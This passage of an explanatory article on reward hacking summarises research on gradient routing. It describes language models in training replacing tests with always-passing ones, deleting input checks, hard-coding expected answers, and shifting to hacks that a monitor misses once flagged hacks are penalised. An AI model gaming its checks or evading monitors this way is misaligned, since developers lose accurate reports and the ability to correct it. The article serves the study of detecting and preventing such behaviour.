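The annotators were also programs, and Singha designed them to disagree about the traps. One gave steady, cautious rewards, another rated the traps as mildly attractive, and the third rated them almost at random. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can use disagreement as a warning, but not that people would disagree where the rewards are wrong. Singha explicitly assumes that reward errors are larger where disagreement is larger. When Christiano and colleagues' robot hand only seemed to be holding an object, the camera view misled every judge in the same way, so this method would have had no disagreement to detect. The method can also reduce rewards for good behaviour that people disagree about. To use it, the designer doesn't need to know the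 intended reward but does need to know that disagreement is a reliable sign of error.

### When a monitor misses some hacks

Language models can take so many shortcuts that developers often use a *monitor*, a program or another model that flags suspicious responses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* how penalising the flagged responses can fail.

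In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on a number game. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to reach 98 using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, and earns the full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the problem to an easier one. A monitor caught every test that always passes and nothing else.

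With a penalty for flagged responses, the model stopped using such tests. But it learned to delete the check on the numbers, which it did in about 26% of its responses, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The rewards would lead us to expect this. Before this training, the model solved about 60% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt had an expected reward of about 0.6. Deleting the check makes the problem easier and still earns 1 when the result passes. A larger penalty lowers the reward only for the detected hack, so it doesn't make an honest attempt more rewarding than the undetected one.

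Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to control which parameters each response updates, rather than to change the reward. They add two small sets of parameters to the model and delete one of them after training. Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged responses update only the set that will be deleted. The reward stays the same whether or not the monitor flags a hack, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. Some of the training uses other tasks with only the permanent set switched on, to make sure it works alone.

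| Training on the number game | Responses that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged responses | About 26% |
| Two sets of parameters, but no routing | About 22% |
| Gradient routing | 1.6% |

Before the deletion, up to 38% of the gradient-routing model's responses used tests that always pass. Since the detected hack worked, training gave the model little incentive to try the undetected ones. After the deletion, its solve rate on a version it couldn't hack was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The benefit extended to unfamiliar coding problems, where a model can cheat by writing the test's expected answers into its program. The penalised model did this in 28.8% of responses, compared with 7.6% for the model trained with routing and 8.8% before training.

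A simpler test used six toy tasks and a model with 135 million parameters. In one task, the model received a reward of 1 for answering a question such as "What color is a banana?" and another 0.1 for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed", and with a penalty, the model consistently used "indeed". Gradient routing reduced hacking more than any other method across the six tasks, but the model often did worse at the actual task than it did with a penalty.

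This drawback arises partly because some useful skills end up in the parameters that the researchers delete. If the model hacks in every response, it also has no legitimate successes to learn from. A hack survives if the monitor misses it and it is too different from the hacks the monitor catches.

The developer must know enough about the intended objective to recognise some of the hacks, and the undetected hacks must either resemble those or be less likely to be exploited by the model. The method also benefits from tasks that the model can't hack, which may be hard to find. Without the extra training on the permanent parameters, performance fell almost to zero on two of the toy tasks but did not differ significantly on the number game.

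### How far do these tests resemble real training?

The experiments are realistic in some ways, since developers train language models with imperfect checks and real monitors miss things. But Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to undetected hacking, and they did not measure how often this happens elsewhere. Their monitors were simple programs with a fixed blind spot, whereas a developer might use a language model with less predictable errors. The reinforcement learning tasks also ended after a single response. Before training, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on examples that made it try hacks more consistently.

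The results also depend on how often the task rewards honest solutions. When only half of the prompts in the number game allowed hacking, all methods performed similarly on the version that couldn't be hacked. In that setting, inoculation prompting, which tells the model that hacking is acceptable, worked as well as gradient routing and needed no monitor during training.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded solutions to coding tasks with up to 64 turns. Half of the solutions contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When later instructed to hack, the model trained with gradient routing did so in none of 99 tasks, while an untrained model and one trained only on honest solutions each hacked in about 30%. Without this instruction, most methods had low hack rates, and the advantage of gradient routing was unclear. Each method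 had only one training run. The model was also imitating fixed examples, so it could not discover new ways to evade the monitor.

### Repairing the environment and checking the outcome

A direct way to prevent cheating in the number game is to stop the model from changing the test. In the version where half the prompts allowed hacking, the program ignored any changes to the test or the numbers on the other half. Models still learned to solve the game honestly, even those that hacked at every opportunity on the remaining prompts. Closing some loopholes helps, but it doesn't teach a model not to exploit the others. Thaman's repairs removed most exploits without reducing success, but they also left some shortcuts open.

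To make such a repair, the designer has to know which actions are illegitimate but doesn't have to measure success perfectly. For example, a designer can block edits to the test knowing only that no legitimate solution requires them. But each new gap needs its own repair, and a repair can also block unusual but acceptable solutions.

Designers can find gaps between the stated reward and the task outcome by logging the two separately. In the cleaning grid, this means counting deliveries as well as reading the sensor. The sensor reading rose by 2 for the robot that hid dirt and by 3 for the one that delivered some, while their delivery counts of 0 and 2 showed the difference much more clearly. Ward and colleagues measured the outcome separately with a second test that the model could not edit. They point out that without this test, a developer might have concluded that the penalised model was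 free of hacks, because the monitor no longer flagged anything.

This log does not prevent hacking by itself, and it has to stay out of the reward. If an agent trains on the log, or the designer repeatedly uses it to select agents, it becomes another target that an agent can exploit. The designer also has to recognise success, though only in a sample of cases. If 26% of responses are hacks and a careful check always catches them, checking ten randomly chosen responses will reveal at least one hack about 95% of the time. At a hack rate of 1.6%, the designer would have to check about 186 responses to have the same chance of finding one.
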